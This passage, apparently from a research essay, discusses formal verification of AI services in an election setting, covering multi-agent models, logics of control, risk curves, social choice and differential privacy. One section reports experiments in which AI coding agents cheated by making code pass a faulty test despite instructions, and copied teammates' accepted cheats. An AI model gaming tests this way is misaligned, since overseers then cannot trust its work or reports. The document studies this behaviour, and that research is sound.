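For an election service, the utility might be the number of questions answered, and the belief might be a probability that polling day has moved. A communication might be the message "polling day is now Friday". A norm might be to take dates only from the official register. In the example of the 20 services, that norm would stop errors passing between them and bring the total back down from 16% to 8%. A model therefore needs communications to represent the copying and norms to represent the remedy.

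Critch and Krueger recommend a ready-made framework for stating theorems about groups, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It extends the POMDP from one agent to several. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by these components:

- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state
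- a set of actions for each agent
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and what all the agents do
- a reward for the whole group, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions
- a set of observations for each agent, with the probability of each combination of observations
- a horizon T, which is the number of steps

Each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of observations. A joint policy consists of one rule per agent for making these choices. The problem is to decide whether any joint policy achieves an expected total reward of at least K.

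For example, one correction service might cover the north of a country and another the south. Every week, each service sees whether reports of a false polling date are rising in its own region, but doesn't see the other's reports, and decides whether to publish a correction. The pair loses 100 points if m reaches 10%, and 1 point whenever both publish in the same week, because duplicate corrections confuse people.

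The framework suits a team with a single goal. If the model includes rival campaigns, each with its own reward, it becomes a partially observable stochastic game.

### Why no method is fast in every case

In this example, a service's plan for a single week is one of two actions. A plan for two weeks specifies a first action and then one for each of the two possible observations, so there are 2³ = 8 such plans. A plan for eight weeks specifies 255 actions, which gives 2²⁵⁵ plans, or about 6 × 10⁷⁶. The two services together have about 3 × 10¹⁵³ joint policies.

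Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP efficiently. With two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states, the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor, with rules about which types of tile may lie next to each other. On a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, forty coin tosses pick two squares. Each agent sees one of them and has to name a tile for it, and the pair loses if the two answers break a rule. The agents can be certain of never losing only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire floor, so a game that takes 41 steps can contain a puzzle with over a million squares.

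Mathematicians have proved that some problems in NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, so Dec-POMDPs have none either. This result does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the worst case to take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n, but nobody has proved that.

Finding an approximately optimal policy is also hard, according to *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026). If the process has no time limit, no algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that comes within any chosen margin of it.

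These results concern the worst case, and special structure can make a problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete if the agents' combined observations reveal the state and no agent's actions affect another agent's surroundings or observations. The two correction services don't meet the second condition, because people in the north talk to people in the south.

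Verification takes less computation when the services' software is fixed, because the verifier then has to evaluate one joint policy instead of searching for one. But the time needed for the standard evaluation still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Voters have no fixed software, so a proof would also have to cover every way they might behave.

### Formulas about what a group can bring about

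A requirement that people keep control of their institutions is about what they could make happen if they chose to, whereas ordinary temporal logic describes what will happen. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such a requirement. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F p means that the members of group A have a joint strategy that makes p true at some point, whatever everybody else does.

With this operator, the requirement that voters can always get the election service withdrawn becomes

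⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G ⟨⟨voters⟩⟩ F withdrawn

The symbol ∅ stands for a group with no members, which controls nothing, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G means "at every moment, whatever anybody does". The formula therefore rules out any course of events after which voters could no longer get rid of the service. Such an outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear most, an irreversible loss of human influence.

A probabilistic version of the logic, set out in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), can also express the limit on m. In a model that ends after eight weeks, it would be

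⟨⟨office, services⟩⟩^≥0.999 G (m < 0.10)

This means that the electoral office and the services have a joint strategy that keeps m below 10% with probability at least 0.999. The election formula from the first section required m to actually stay low, whereas this one requires only that the office and the services be able to keep it low.

This is a serious weakness for society-wide criteria. The operator ⟨⟨voters⟩⟩ treats 50 million people as a team that can adopt any joint strategy. If a petition with 30 million signatures would force the service to close, the withdrawal formula is true, even if everyone is waiting for someone else to sign first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which elections continue but matter less and less, and the formula might remain true throughout.

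Strategy logic is more expressive because it has variables that stand for strategies. A formula can require that voters have a joint strategy that leads to withdrawal and that none of them would gain by abandoning alone. This is closer to real control because people would have a reason to follow the strategy.

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) summarises how checking time grows with the expressiveness of the logic. Checking an ATL formula takes polynomial time in the size of the model, though the model itself usually grows exponentially with the number of agents. ATL\*, which allows richer combinations of temporal operators, takes doubly exponential time. For strategy logic, no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the time. All these figures assume that every agent sees the complete state. If agents see only part of it and remember everything they have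 seen, no algorithm can check every ATL formula (*VITAMIN*, 2024). Tools therefore limit the agents' memory or treat them as seeing the complete state.

### What current tools can handle

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli built a checker for ATL\* and tried it on models of increasing size. It handled over 3 million states in under an hour and a half, while a version that listed the states one by one needed over 27 hours for fewer than 500,000. Long formulas were also a problem, and one with 19 nested conditions exhausted the computer's resources.

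They also modelled a cyberattack in which two defenders protect five servers from one attacker. The checker calculated the smallest shared budget that would guarantee the defenders a win, which was between 10 and 14 units depending on how readily they acted on suspicious signs. A regulator would like the same kind of answer about an election, such as how many corrections an electoral office must be able to send to keep m below 10%, but an election involves far more agents than the three in this model.

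Researchers have already used elections with very few voters as a test case. In *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) modelled an Estonian-style vote in which people vote by post, online or on paper, and a coercer punishes those who disobey. One property to check was that a voter ordered to abstain can escape punishment only by abstaining. The model had about 79 million states with four voters and three candidates, and with five voters the checker ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes.

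Kim and colleagues then removed variables not needed for the property, which produces a sound over-approximation. This raised the limit to six or seven voters. The benefit depended heavily on which variables they removed, and removing the vote tally made no difference. The voters in this model hold no beliefs about polling day and never talk to each other, so a model of m would need more states per voter.

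More agents can be modelled and checked when they are programs with known behaviour. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025), ordinary model checking reached its limit at 23 trained agents and about 100 million states, while a specialised method handled more than 100 agents. The specialised method has to query each agent for its next action, which can't be done with voters, and the time this took was its main limitation.

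*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) treats guarantees about joint behaviour in open systems of many agents as a goal for future research, because current methods of building provably correct strategies need explicit, finite models and rigid assumptions about how agents interact. Critch and Krueger think even failure would be informative, because if the relationships between very powerful AI systems prove too complex to arrange safely, researchers could advise governments to allow at most one such system, or none. This would simplify the AI side of the model, but the model would still have to include all the voters.

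### Counting people instead of tracking them

If voters are interchangeable, a checker can record how many are in each state instead of tracking each one. For example, if each voter has the right date, has the wrong date or has no idea, N voters give (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 possible sets of counts.

| Voters | States when tracking each voter | States when only counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
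| 100 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 5,151 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁴⁷⁷ | 501,501 |
| 50 million | a number with about 24 million digits | about 10¹⁵ |

Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, state exactly when counting is valid for a Dec-POMDP. All agents in a group must have the same possible actions and observations. Swapping two agents' actions must not change the reward or the probabilities of what happens next, and swapping their observations must not change the probability of those observations.

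An earlier method counted how many agents took each action and made each observation. This shrank the model but greatly increased the number of possible policies, because each policy had to specify a response to every possible count. Karabulut and Braun solved this problem by counting how many agents follow each policy instead. With 12 agents and 8 available policies, there are about 69 billion ways to assign policies to agents, but only 50,388 different counts.

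The saving depends on having few groups. If 100 voters fall into four language communities of 25, there are about 15 billion combinations of counts. If every voter forms their own group, the number returns to 5 × 10⁴⁷.

Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every possible number of agents at once. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) builds agents from a few templates and checks that no unsafe state is reachable, however many copies of each template there are. Some systems have a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which the answer stays the same. For example, if voters learn dates only from each other and all start with the right one, a wrong date can never appear, and checking two voters is enough to prove this for any number. However, *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes that many systems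 have no cutoff, even for basic properties.

This approach does not work well for limits on a share of the population. One mistaken voter breaches such a limit in an electorate of ten but is negligible in one of a million, so a result for a small electorate may not hold for a large one.

For very large populations, mathematicians often use a mean-field limit. As the number of interchangeable people grows, random differences between them average out, and an equation can describe the shares directly. For a rumour about polling day, a simple one is

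dm/dt = βm(1 − m) − γm

The left side is the rate at which m changes. On the right, β is the number of people each mistaken voter would mislead per week if everyone else still had the right date, and γ is the weekly rate at which mistaken voters learn the right date.

If m starts at 1%, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, it reaches 9.4% after eight weeks, which is just within the limit. With β = 0.55 it reaches 13.2%. In an electorate of 50 million, chance would typically shift the 9.4% by about 0.02 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty is about β and γ. The equation describes an infinite electorate, so a proof would also need a bound on its error for 50 million people.

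Real voters are not interchangeable, because some have far larger audiences than others and officials can do things that ordinary citizens can't. People also talk mostly to others like themselves. Suppose a tenth of voters talk only among themselves and pass on rumours at a rate of β = 1, while the rate for the rest is 0.44, which keeps the average at 0.5. With γ = 0.2 in both groups, 71% of the small group and 6.4% of the others are mistaken after eight weeks. Overall, m is then 12.8%, compared with 9.4% from the equation for a single mixed population.

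### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

AI agents also behave differently depending on which other agents they can see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that made their code pass the faulty test anyway counted as cheating.

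When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each entry. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, before the record had any entries, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, not to teamwork itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without it, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty.

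Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more of them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is a good result, but it is consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 3.5%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. In networks without warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

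A model that only counts cheaters would not capture how their positions in the network affect the spread of cheating. Suppose seven agents in a network are cheating and the rest follow those two rates. If the seven are in a tight cluster, they have 12 neighbours outside it, and about 10 more agents cheat in the next round. If they are far apart, they have 42 neighbours, and about 23 more agents cheat.

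Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem, so the cheating did not last. All the network agents used the same model, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread, but those agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

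Still, an evaluator who tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a team. The environment model E for an AI agent has to include other agents' work and any labels showing which work has been accepted.

### Several services in one election

The safest way to impose the norm about dates on the 20 election services is in code. If a small program in each service copies every date from the official register, nothing another service publishes can change the dates it prints. A proof about one service then covers any number of them, because it assumes nothing about the others. Putting the norm in the network's instructions would be weaker, since Vaid's agents cheated despite instructions not to.

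The program protects only dates and addresses. The services may still pick up misleading explanations from each other, for example about who needs to bring identification. Developers could test for this by showing each service wrong answers from the others, including some labelled as approved.

The voters are harder to model, but a verifier could use the mean-field equation with separate groups and a range of values for each rate. In the divided electorate above, m reached 12.8%. If faster corrections raised γ from 0.2 to 0.3 in both groups, m would peak at 8.3% and stay within the limit. An electoral office could use this result to decide how quickly it must respond to rumours. It would first have to measure β separately in each community, and a new messaging group could change those values during the campaign.

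## Who decides what counts as safe enough?

Even if an electoral office had measured how rumours spread in every community, it would still need another source for the figures 10% and 0.001. Together, these figures set how many misled voters a society will tolerate, and how often.

With 50 million voters, a limit of 10% lets a service mislead almost 5 million of them. A candidate who lost by 200,000 votes would consider that far too many. A charity whose clients never open official letters might accept it if a stricter limit would shut the service down. If 100 countries each held an election with a service that only just met the 0.001 limit on the probability of a breach, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10%, even though 0.001 looks strict for a single election.

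Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the figures for what counts as safe enough. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI says only that this should "ideally" happen, so a regulator or a company could still choose the figures alone.

### A limit for each size of accident

The election formula has only one threshold, so it treats a breach that misleads 10% of voters like one that misleads everybody. A service with a 0.0009 chance of misleading the entire electorate would pass. Older industries avoid this with the societal risk curves mentioned earlier. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch engineering text, gives the usual form of the limit for fatal accidents:

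yearly frequency of accidents with n or more deaths ≤ C / n^α

C is the frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and α determines how quickly the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. The Netherlands uses C = 0.001 and α = 2 for each major industrial site.

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit (α = 2) | Same C with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
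| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | once in 100,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | once in a billion years | once in a million years |

Choosing α is as much a value judgement as choosing C. Engineers call α = 1 risk-neutral because an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. With α = 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. TU Delft's text explains this stricter requirement by the public's aversion to large disasters, since people may react differently to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

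A review by the Danish EPA (2009) found European practice converging on the Dutch values. British policy instead started from a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable at a site if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's workplace safety regulator has since withdrawn, drew a line with α = 1 through that point and noted that recent research had questioned any extra weight for large accidents. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows one accident in 2.5 million years, so the British limit is 500 times looser. Part of this gap reflects the lines' different legal effects. Dutch authorities may approve a site above their line if they give reasons, whereas the British figure marks the edge of what is intolerable.

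British regulators also use a middle band, in which a company must reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The HSE guidance mentions a cost of ten times the benefit as a possible maximum, and values preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. A verifier could check which band a system falls in. To check whether a company has met its duty in the middle band, it would also need the cost of every further measure the company could take and a monetary value for harms such as misleading a voter.

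A curve for the election that keeps the original limit at 10% and uses α = 2 could have three parts:

P≤0.1 [ F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.01) ]

P≤0.001 [ F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.10) ]

P≤0.00004 [ F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.50) ]

The service with a 0.0009 chance of misleading everybody now fails the third part. With α = 1, the three probabilities would be 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0002. People who worry most about small, frequent errors should prefer α = 1, and people who fear a collapse of the whole election should prefer α = 2.

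Dutch flood engineers have a method for finding such numbers. They assume that accident statistics show which risks a society accepts. Their baseline is a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, roughly what young men face in traffic. They multiply this by 100 for a voluntary activity such as mountain climbing, and by 0.01 for a factory that neighbours neither chose nor benefit from. Someone who hears the wrong election date from a neighbour didn't choose to use the election service, and so might be owed a stricter limit than its users. The method needs a long record of accidents, which a new AI service can't have.

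According to the *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, Parliament decides what counts as safe enough for major industrial hazards in the UK, taking advice from experts and consulting the people affected. This works less well for the election limit, because members of parliament are candidates and have a personal interest in how many voters a service may mislead, and in which ones.

### What AI companies use instead

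*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI with industries that have numerical limits. In US aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing may happen at most once in a billion flight hours, and the regulator sets that figure, not the manufacturers. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. For example, a company might require closer monitoring for a model that persuades people better than experts do. Such a threshold sets no limit on m, the share of misled voters.

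*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI, and found that no developer had explicitly set one. As a first step, it suggests that developers describe a harmful scenario in words and attach a probability to it. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company's framework 0% on this point because it referred to "severe public safety risks" without giving a number.

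A number also has to mean the same thing to everyone who applies it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. The election formula would meet that standard only after someone defined who counts as misled.

Many developers measure how much risk a model adds compared with an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow unnoticed. If each new information service is allowed to mislead one percentage point more voters than the last, ten releases can add ten points even though each one complies. A fixed limit on m doesn't have this weakness.

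### Two fair rules that contradict each other

Suppose the people who set the limits also want AI systems to treat groups fairly. An electoral office uses an AI system to flag entries on the register that look out of date, and flagged voters have to prove their address before they can vote. Half of the entries are out of date in a student district, compared with a fifth in a settled suburb. In both places, the system flags 80% of the outdated entries (a true positive rate of 0.8) and 20% of the valid ones (a false positive rate of 0.2).

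| Per 1,000 voters | Student district | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated entries | 500 | 200 |
| Outdated entries flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Valid entries flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |

The system makes mistakes at the same rates in both districts, so it meets one common definition of fairness. Another definition requires a flag to be equally reliable wherever the voter lives. By that definition, the system is unfair to the suburb, where half of the flagged voters have done nothing wrong.

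This conflict is general. If p is the share of outdated entries in a district, the odds that a flag is right are

p / (1 − p) × true positive rate / false positive rate

For the students this is 1 × 4 = 4, or four correct flags for each wrong one. For the suburb it is 0.25 × 4 = 1. When the error rates are equal, the second fraction is the same in both districts, so the odds can match only if p matches. The exceptions are systems that never flag a valid entry and systems that never flag an outdated one. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a similar result for systems that give people risk scores. No score can meet all three fairness conditions they considered unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

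A verifier checking both demands would therefore reject every system that catches some outdated entries and makes some mistakes, however good its engineers were. It might accept a system that flags nobody, since that system has equal error rates and no unreliable flags. A good tool could at least prove, before anyone built a system, that no useful one can meet both demands.

Someone would then have to decide which demand to relax. If engineers cut the false positive rate in the suburb to 5%, flags would be 80% reliable in both districts, but among voters with valid entries, students would be four times as likely as suburban voters to be flagged. The office could also check flagged addresses itself instead of making voters prove them. That would make both kinds of unfairness matter much less, but people would not find this option by choosing between the formulas.

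### Combining people's judgements

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* argues that designers must decide whose views count and how to measure those views before combining them. For the election, they would have to decide whether to ask citizens living abroad, or sixteen-year-olds who will vote next time. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, is mostly about how to combine views.

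*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests methods based on the median when a panel has to choose a single number. Suppose five panel members want limits on m of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The average is 7.6% and the median is 5%. If the last member exaggerates and asks for 90%, the average rises to 21.6%, but the median stays at 5%.

A specification also has to settle what to measure. Bachmann and colleagues call choosing metrics and thresholds together an open problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that simple ways of combining judgements can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions, so voting on each part separately can fail. Suppose a survey finds that 6% of voters have the wrong date and another 5% have only the closing time wrong, and three officials have to decide whether the service broke its limit.

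| | Does a wrong closing time count? | Limit on m | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | 10% | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | 20% | No |
| Third official | No | 10% | No |
| Majority | Yes | 10% | No |

Each official is consistent. But a majority wants to count closing times, which makes m 11%, a majority wants a limit of 10%, and a majority denies that there was a breach. A specification that included all three majority verdicts would contradict itself.

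Majority preferences can also form a cycle, so that whichever option wins, a majority would rather have a different one. Imagine three equally large groups choosing between a strict limit, a loose limit and no service. The first group prefers strict to loose and loose to none. The second finds strict limits too expensive and prefers loose, then none, then strict. The third distrusts the service and prefers none, then strict, then loose. Two of the three groups prefer strict to loose, two prefer loose to none, and two prefer none to strict.

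In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any voting rule for three or more options lets one person's preferences always decide if it meets three conditions. The rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options only by how people compare those two. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use more information, such as how strongly people feel, but those rules need a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

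Bargaining theory applies to disputes in which each party can walk away. The best-known method, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, where each gain is measured against what that party would get without a deal. Suppose limits of 2%, 5% and 10% give the electoral office gains of 9, 7 and 3, and give the company that runs the service gains of 1, 4 and 8. The products are 9, 28 and 24, so the method picks 5%.

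The result depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If the law lets the company launch without any agreement, failure might be worth 3 more to the company and 4 less to the office. The company would then reject a 2% limit. At 5% the office gains 11 and the company gains 1, for a product of 11. At 10% they gain 7 and 5, for a product of 35. The company gets the looser limit because it could have launched anyway, which few people would call a reason to think 10% is safe enough.

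Every method therefore contains a value judgement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about rules ranging from majority consensus to protecting the worst-off. It asks researchers to report who defines a safety boundary and whether that boundary suppresses some populations more than others.

### ARIA's sociotechnical projects

In October 2024 the Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann now directs, asked for proposals on these problems under the heading TA1.4, Sociotechnical Integration. It offered £3.4 million for up to 18 months of work and planned to later spend another £1 million on evaluating the effects on society. The programme sought ways for diverse groups to deliberate about specifications, bargaining solutions for cases where their goals can't be reconciled, and processes for eliciting societal risk curves from the public. It wanted to adapt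 the curves used in nuclear energy and aviation to high-stakes AI.

ARIA chose six teams. Among them, Aviv Ovadya's team works on deliberation about AI specifications, Cullen O'Keefe's on AI systems that follow the law, and Markus Brill's on combining people's safety preferences.

Brill's project has produced a method for choosing among candidate rules. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society should consent to when each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. The rule they favour excludes any option that fewer than half of the people accept. It also lets a minority block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and

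(size of the minority) / (number of people who accept the option)

is greater than the share of all the options that the minority does not unanimously prefer to it.

Suppose 100 citizens consider ten draft limits. Seventy-five find one draft acceptable. The other 25, who speak a minority language, find it unacceptable and all prefer the same seven others. They can block it because the ratio of their number to everyone else's (25/75, or about 0.33) is greater than the share of drafts they don't prefer to it (3/10, or 0.3). A minority of 8 who all ranked the draft last couldn't block it, because 8/92 is about 0.087 and the share would be 1/10, or 0.1. If they ranked it last on a list of twenty, they could, because the share would fall to 0.05. Whoever writes the list can therefore affect which minorities have a veto.

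Dong and colleagues tested several rules on CoVal, a 2026 dataset in which people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. In 50 of 319 cases, a simple majority rule accepted an answer that a minority should have been able to block. A rule that only protected minorities accepted an answer that fewer than half the people supported in 52 cases. Their favoured rule did neither, but by itself it often accepted answers that some people had rejected even when everyone had approved a different one, so they added a step to remove those answers.

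CoVal is a useful test because real people supplied the judgements. But they were judging short answers, which is much easier than judging a probability of 0.001. The analysis also assumes that people report their views honestly, but campaigners who hoped to gain from confusion would not. An information service used by millions might also change the opinions that the office collected about it.

*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which also received money from Brill's project, applies the same kind of theory to two methods of training AI on human preferences. These methods are closer to how companies build models today than a vote on formal specifications would be. In the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the goal is specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". This standard is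 hard to test because nobody can observe what 50 million people would think after reflecting.

### Can the public argue with a formula?

The best argument for an explicit limit is that people can object to it, as they can to a written definition. A newspaper can print the 10%, an opposition party can campaign for 5%, and a court can ask whether the electoral office enforced either. Dalrymple and colleagues add that quantitative safety assessments would let society mandate a clear level of safety.

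However, few voters can read P≤0.001 [ F≤8 weeks (m ≥ 0.10) ]. An official could put it into plain words that most people could argue about, but they would still miss choices in the definition of m, such as whether closing times count, that can decide whether a service passes. Bachmann and colleagues expect that most of the people affected won't be experts. They suggest deliberative councils, or organisations that represent the public and have technical staff, though the public would then have to trust the organisation instead of the formula.

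Numbers can also lead people to stop arguing too early. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores may create a false sense of precision and encourage "premature closure" around a simplified measure. In the fairness example, if a programmer picks equal error rates without telling anyone, the suburb loses a dispute it never knew about. Once software is built around a formula, the companies and regulators that depend on it have reasons to resist changing it. Having to redo the proofs used to be one of those reasons, but it matters less now that AI can do much of the proving.

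The Dutch rules for industrial sites are one way to keep the question of what is safe enough open to debate. Authorities there treat the curve as a reference and have to justify accepting a risk whether it falls above or below the line. An electoral office could do the same, publishing its reasons with each verdict and reconsidering the 10% and the 0.001 after every election. The drawback is that a YES from the verifier would no longer be enough to let a service run.

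## Does the formula say what was meant, and does it still hold under pressure?

A YES from the verifier is useful only if the formula matches what people meant by the requirement. Any mismatch between them is called the intent-specification gap. There is no agreed formula for "misled", but a few other ideas from public life have formal versions in use, and privacy is the best example.

### Privacy

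Removing names from a database does not protect the people in it. De Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, note that birth date, gender and postal code are together enough to identify 87% of the US population. Differential privacy takes another route, which is to publish only randomised statistics. It compares two databases, t and t′, that differ in one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

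Pr[ M(t) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(t′) ∈ S ]

In words, no result becomes much more likely because a particular person is in the database. The number ε sets the limit. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so one record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Suppose the electoral office asks 2,000 voters when polling day is, and 100 get it wrong. Before publishing the count, the office adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. With ε = 0.1, the noise typically shifts the count by about 10 people, or half a percentage point of the sample. An employer who already knew the other 1,999 answers, and thought the last voter had a 50% chance of being wrong, could raise that estimate to at most about 52.5% after reading the published count.

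Repeated use weakens the guarantee at a known rate, because the values of ε add up. If the same 2,000 people answer every week for eight weeks, the total ε is 0.8, and the factor rises to about 2.2.

De Medeiros and colleagues built SampCert, a library with more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean. It proves the adding-up rule and a second rule, that processing a published result cannot weaken the guarantee. It also proves that the program draws its noise from exactly the right distribution. Earlier software approximated the noise with rounded numbers, and researchers exploited the rounding to break the privacy protection. Amazon Web Services uses the verified code in its products.

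The definition still omits much of what people mean by privacy. If the survey shows that speakers of a minority language mostly have the wrong date, a campaign can target all of them with a false notice, including those who never took part. This doesn't violate differential privacy, because the survey would have shown the same thing without any one respondent. The definition also doesn't cover whether the office should have asked the question, or which staff can read the raw answers. And it protects one record at a time, so if five members of a family would all give the same answer, their records together can change the odds by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65.

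Somebody also has to choose ε. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a proven guarantee that protects hardly anyone. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used the method successfully, but that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can ever be re-identified. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess such claims.

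A looser version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. De Medeiros and colleagues point out that a procedure can satisfy this version and still publish the whole database with probability δ. The election formula similarly permits any outcome in one run out of a thousand.

### Traffic rules and tax law

In 2017 researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed formal versions of several traffic rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them turns "keep a safe distance" into

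d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate B while the car behind accelerates at rate a for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes, at a modest rate b. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 56.5 metres. If B is 6, it falls to about 48 metres. Disagreements about what is safe therefore become disagreements about a braking rate, which people can test on a track. The formula covers only part of careful driving, since a car that leaves 56 metres in rush hour may obey it and still frustrate the drivers behind.

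Tax law was close to a program before anyone formalised it. Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, lets a programmer put each piece of code beside the paragraph of law it implements, so a lawyer can check them together. It has built-in support for general rules followed by exceptions, which is how statutes often work. When its designers encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. Some legal terms still have to be interpreted outside the code. For example, US law exempts up to $250,000 of profit on the sale of a person's principal residence. A program can apply the limit, but if the seller had two houses, a person has to decide which was the principal one.

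All three formalisations worked because people narrowed the requirement to something a program could compute or an instrument could measure. Differential privacy is the most instructive for AI. It constrains only what a program publishes, so it needs no model of who will read the result or what they already know. The limit on m, the share of mistaken voters, constrains what people believe after they read the output. A rule that the election service must copy every date from the official register is much closer to differential privacy, though both leave a lot out.

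### AI systems as translators

Several research groups have measured how well AI systems turn plain-language requirements into formal specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 problems from programming contests. In a simplified example, the program must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any place where the number occurs is too weak, and one that forbids repeated numbers in the list is too strong. The researchers checked each specification against the contest's official tests and inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the specifications right, other leading models 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models about a quarter. The models often wrote incorrect specifications for problems they could solve with a correct program.

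*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) set models a harder task, describing a whole system in TLA+, a language for systems with many parts acting at once. The test used 100 of the collection's 1,300 specifications. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was correct on 16%, although 87% of its answers were grammatical. Many failures were only mismatched names, and its score rose to 26% when the prompt supplied the names the checker expected. All the leading models in this test date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

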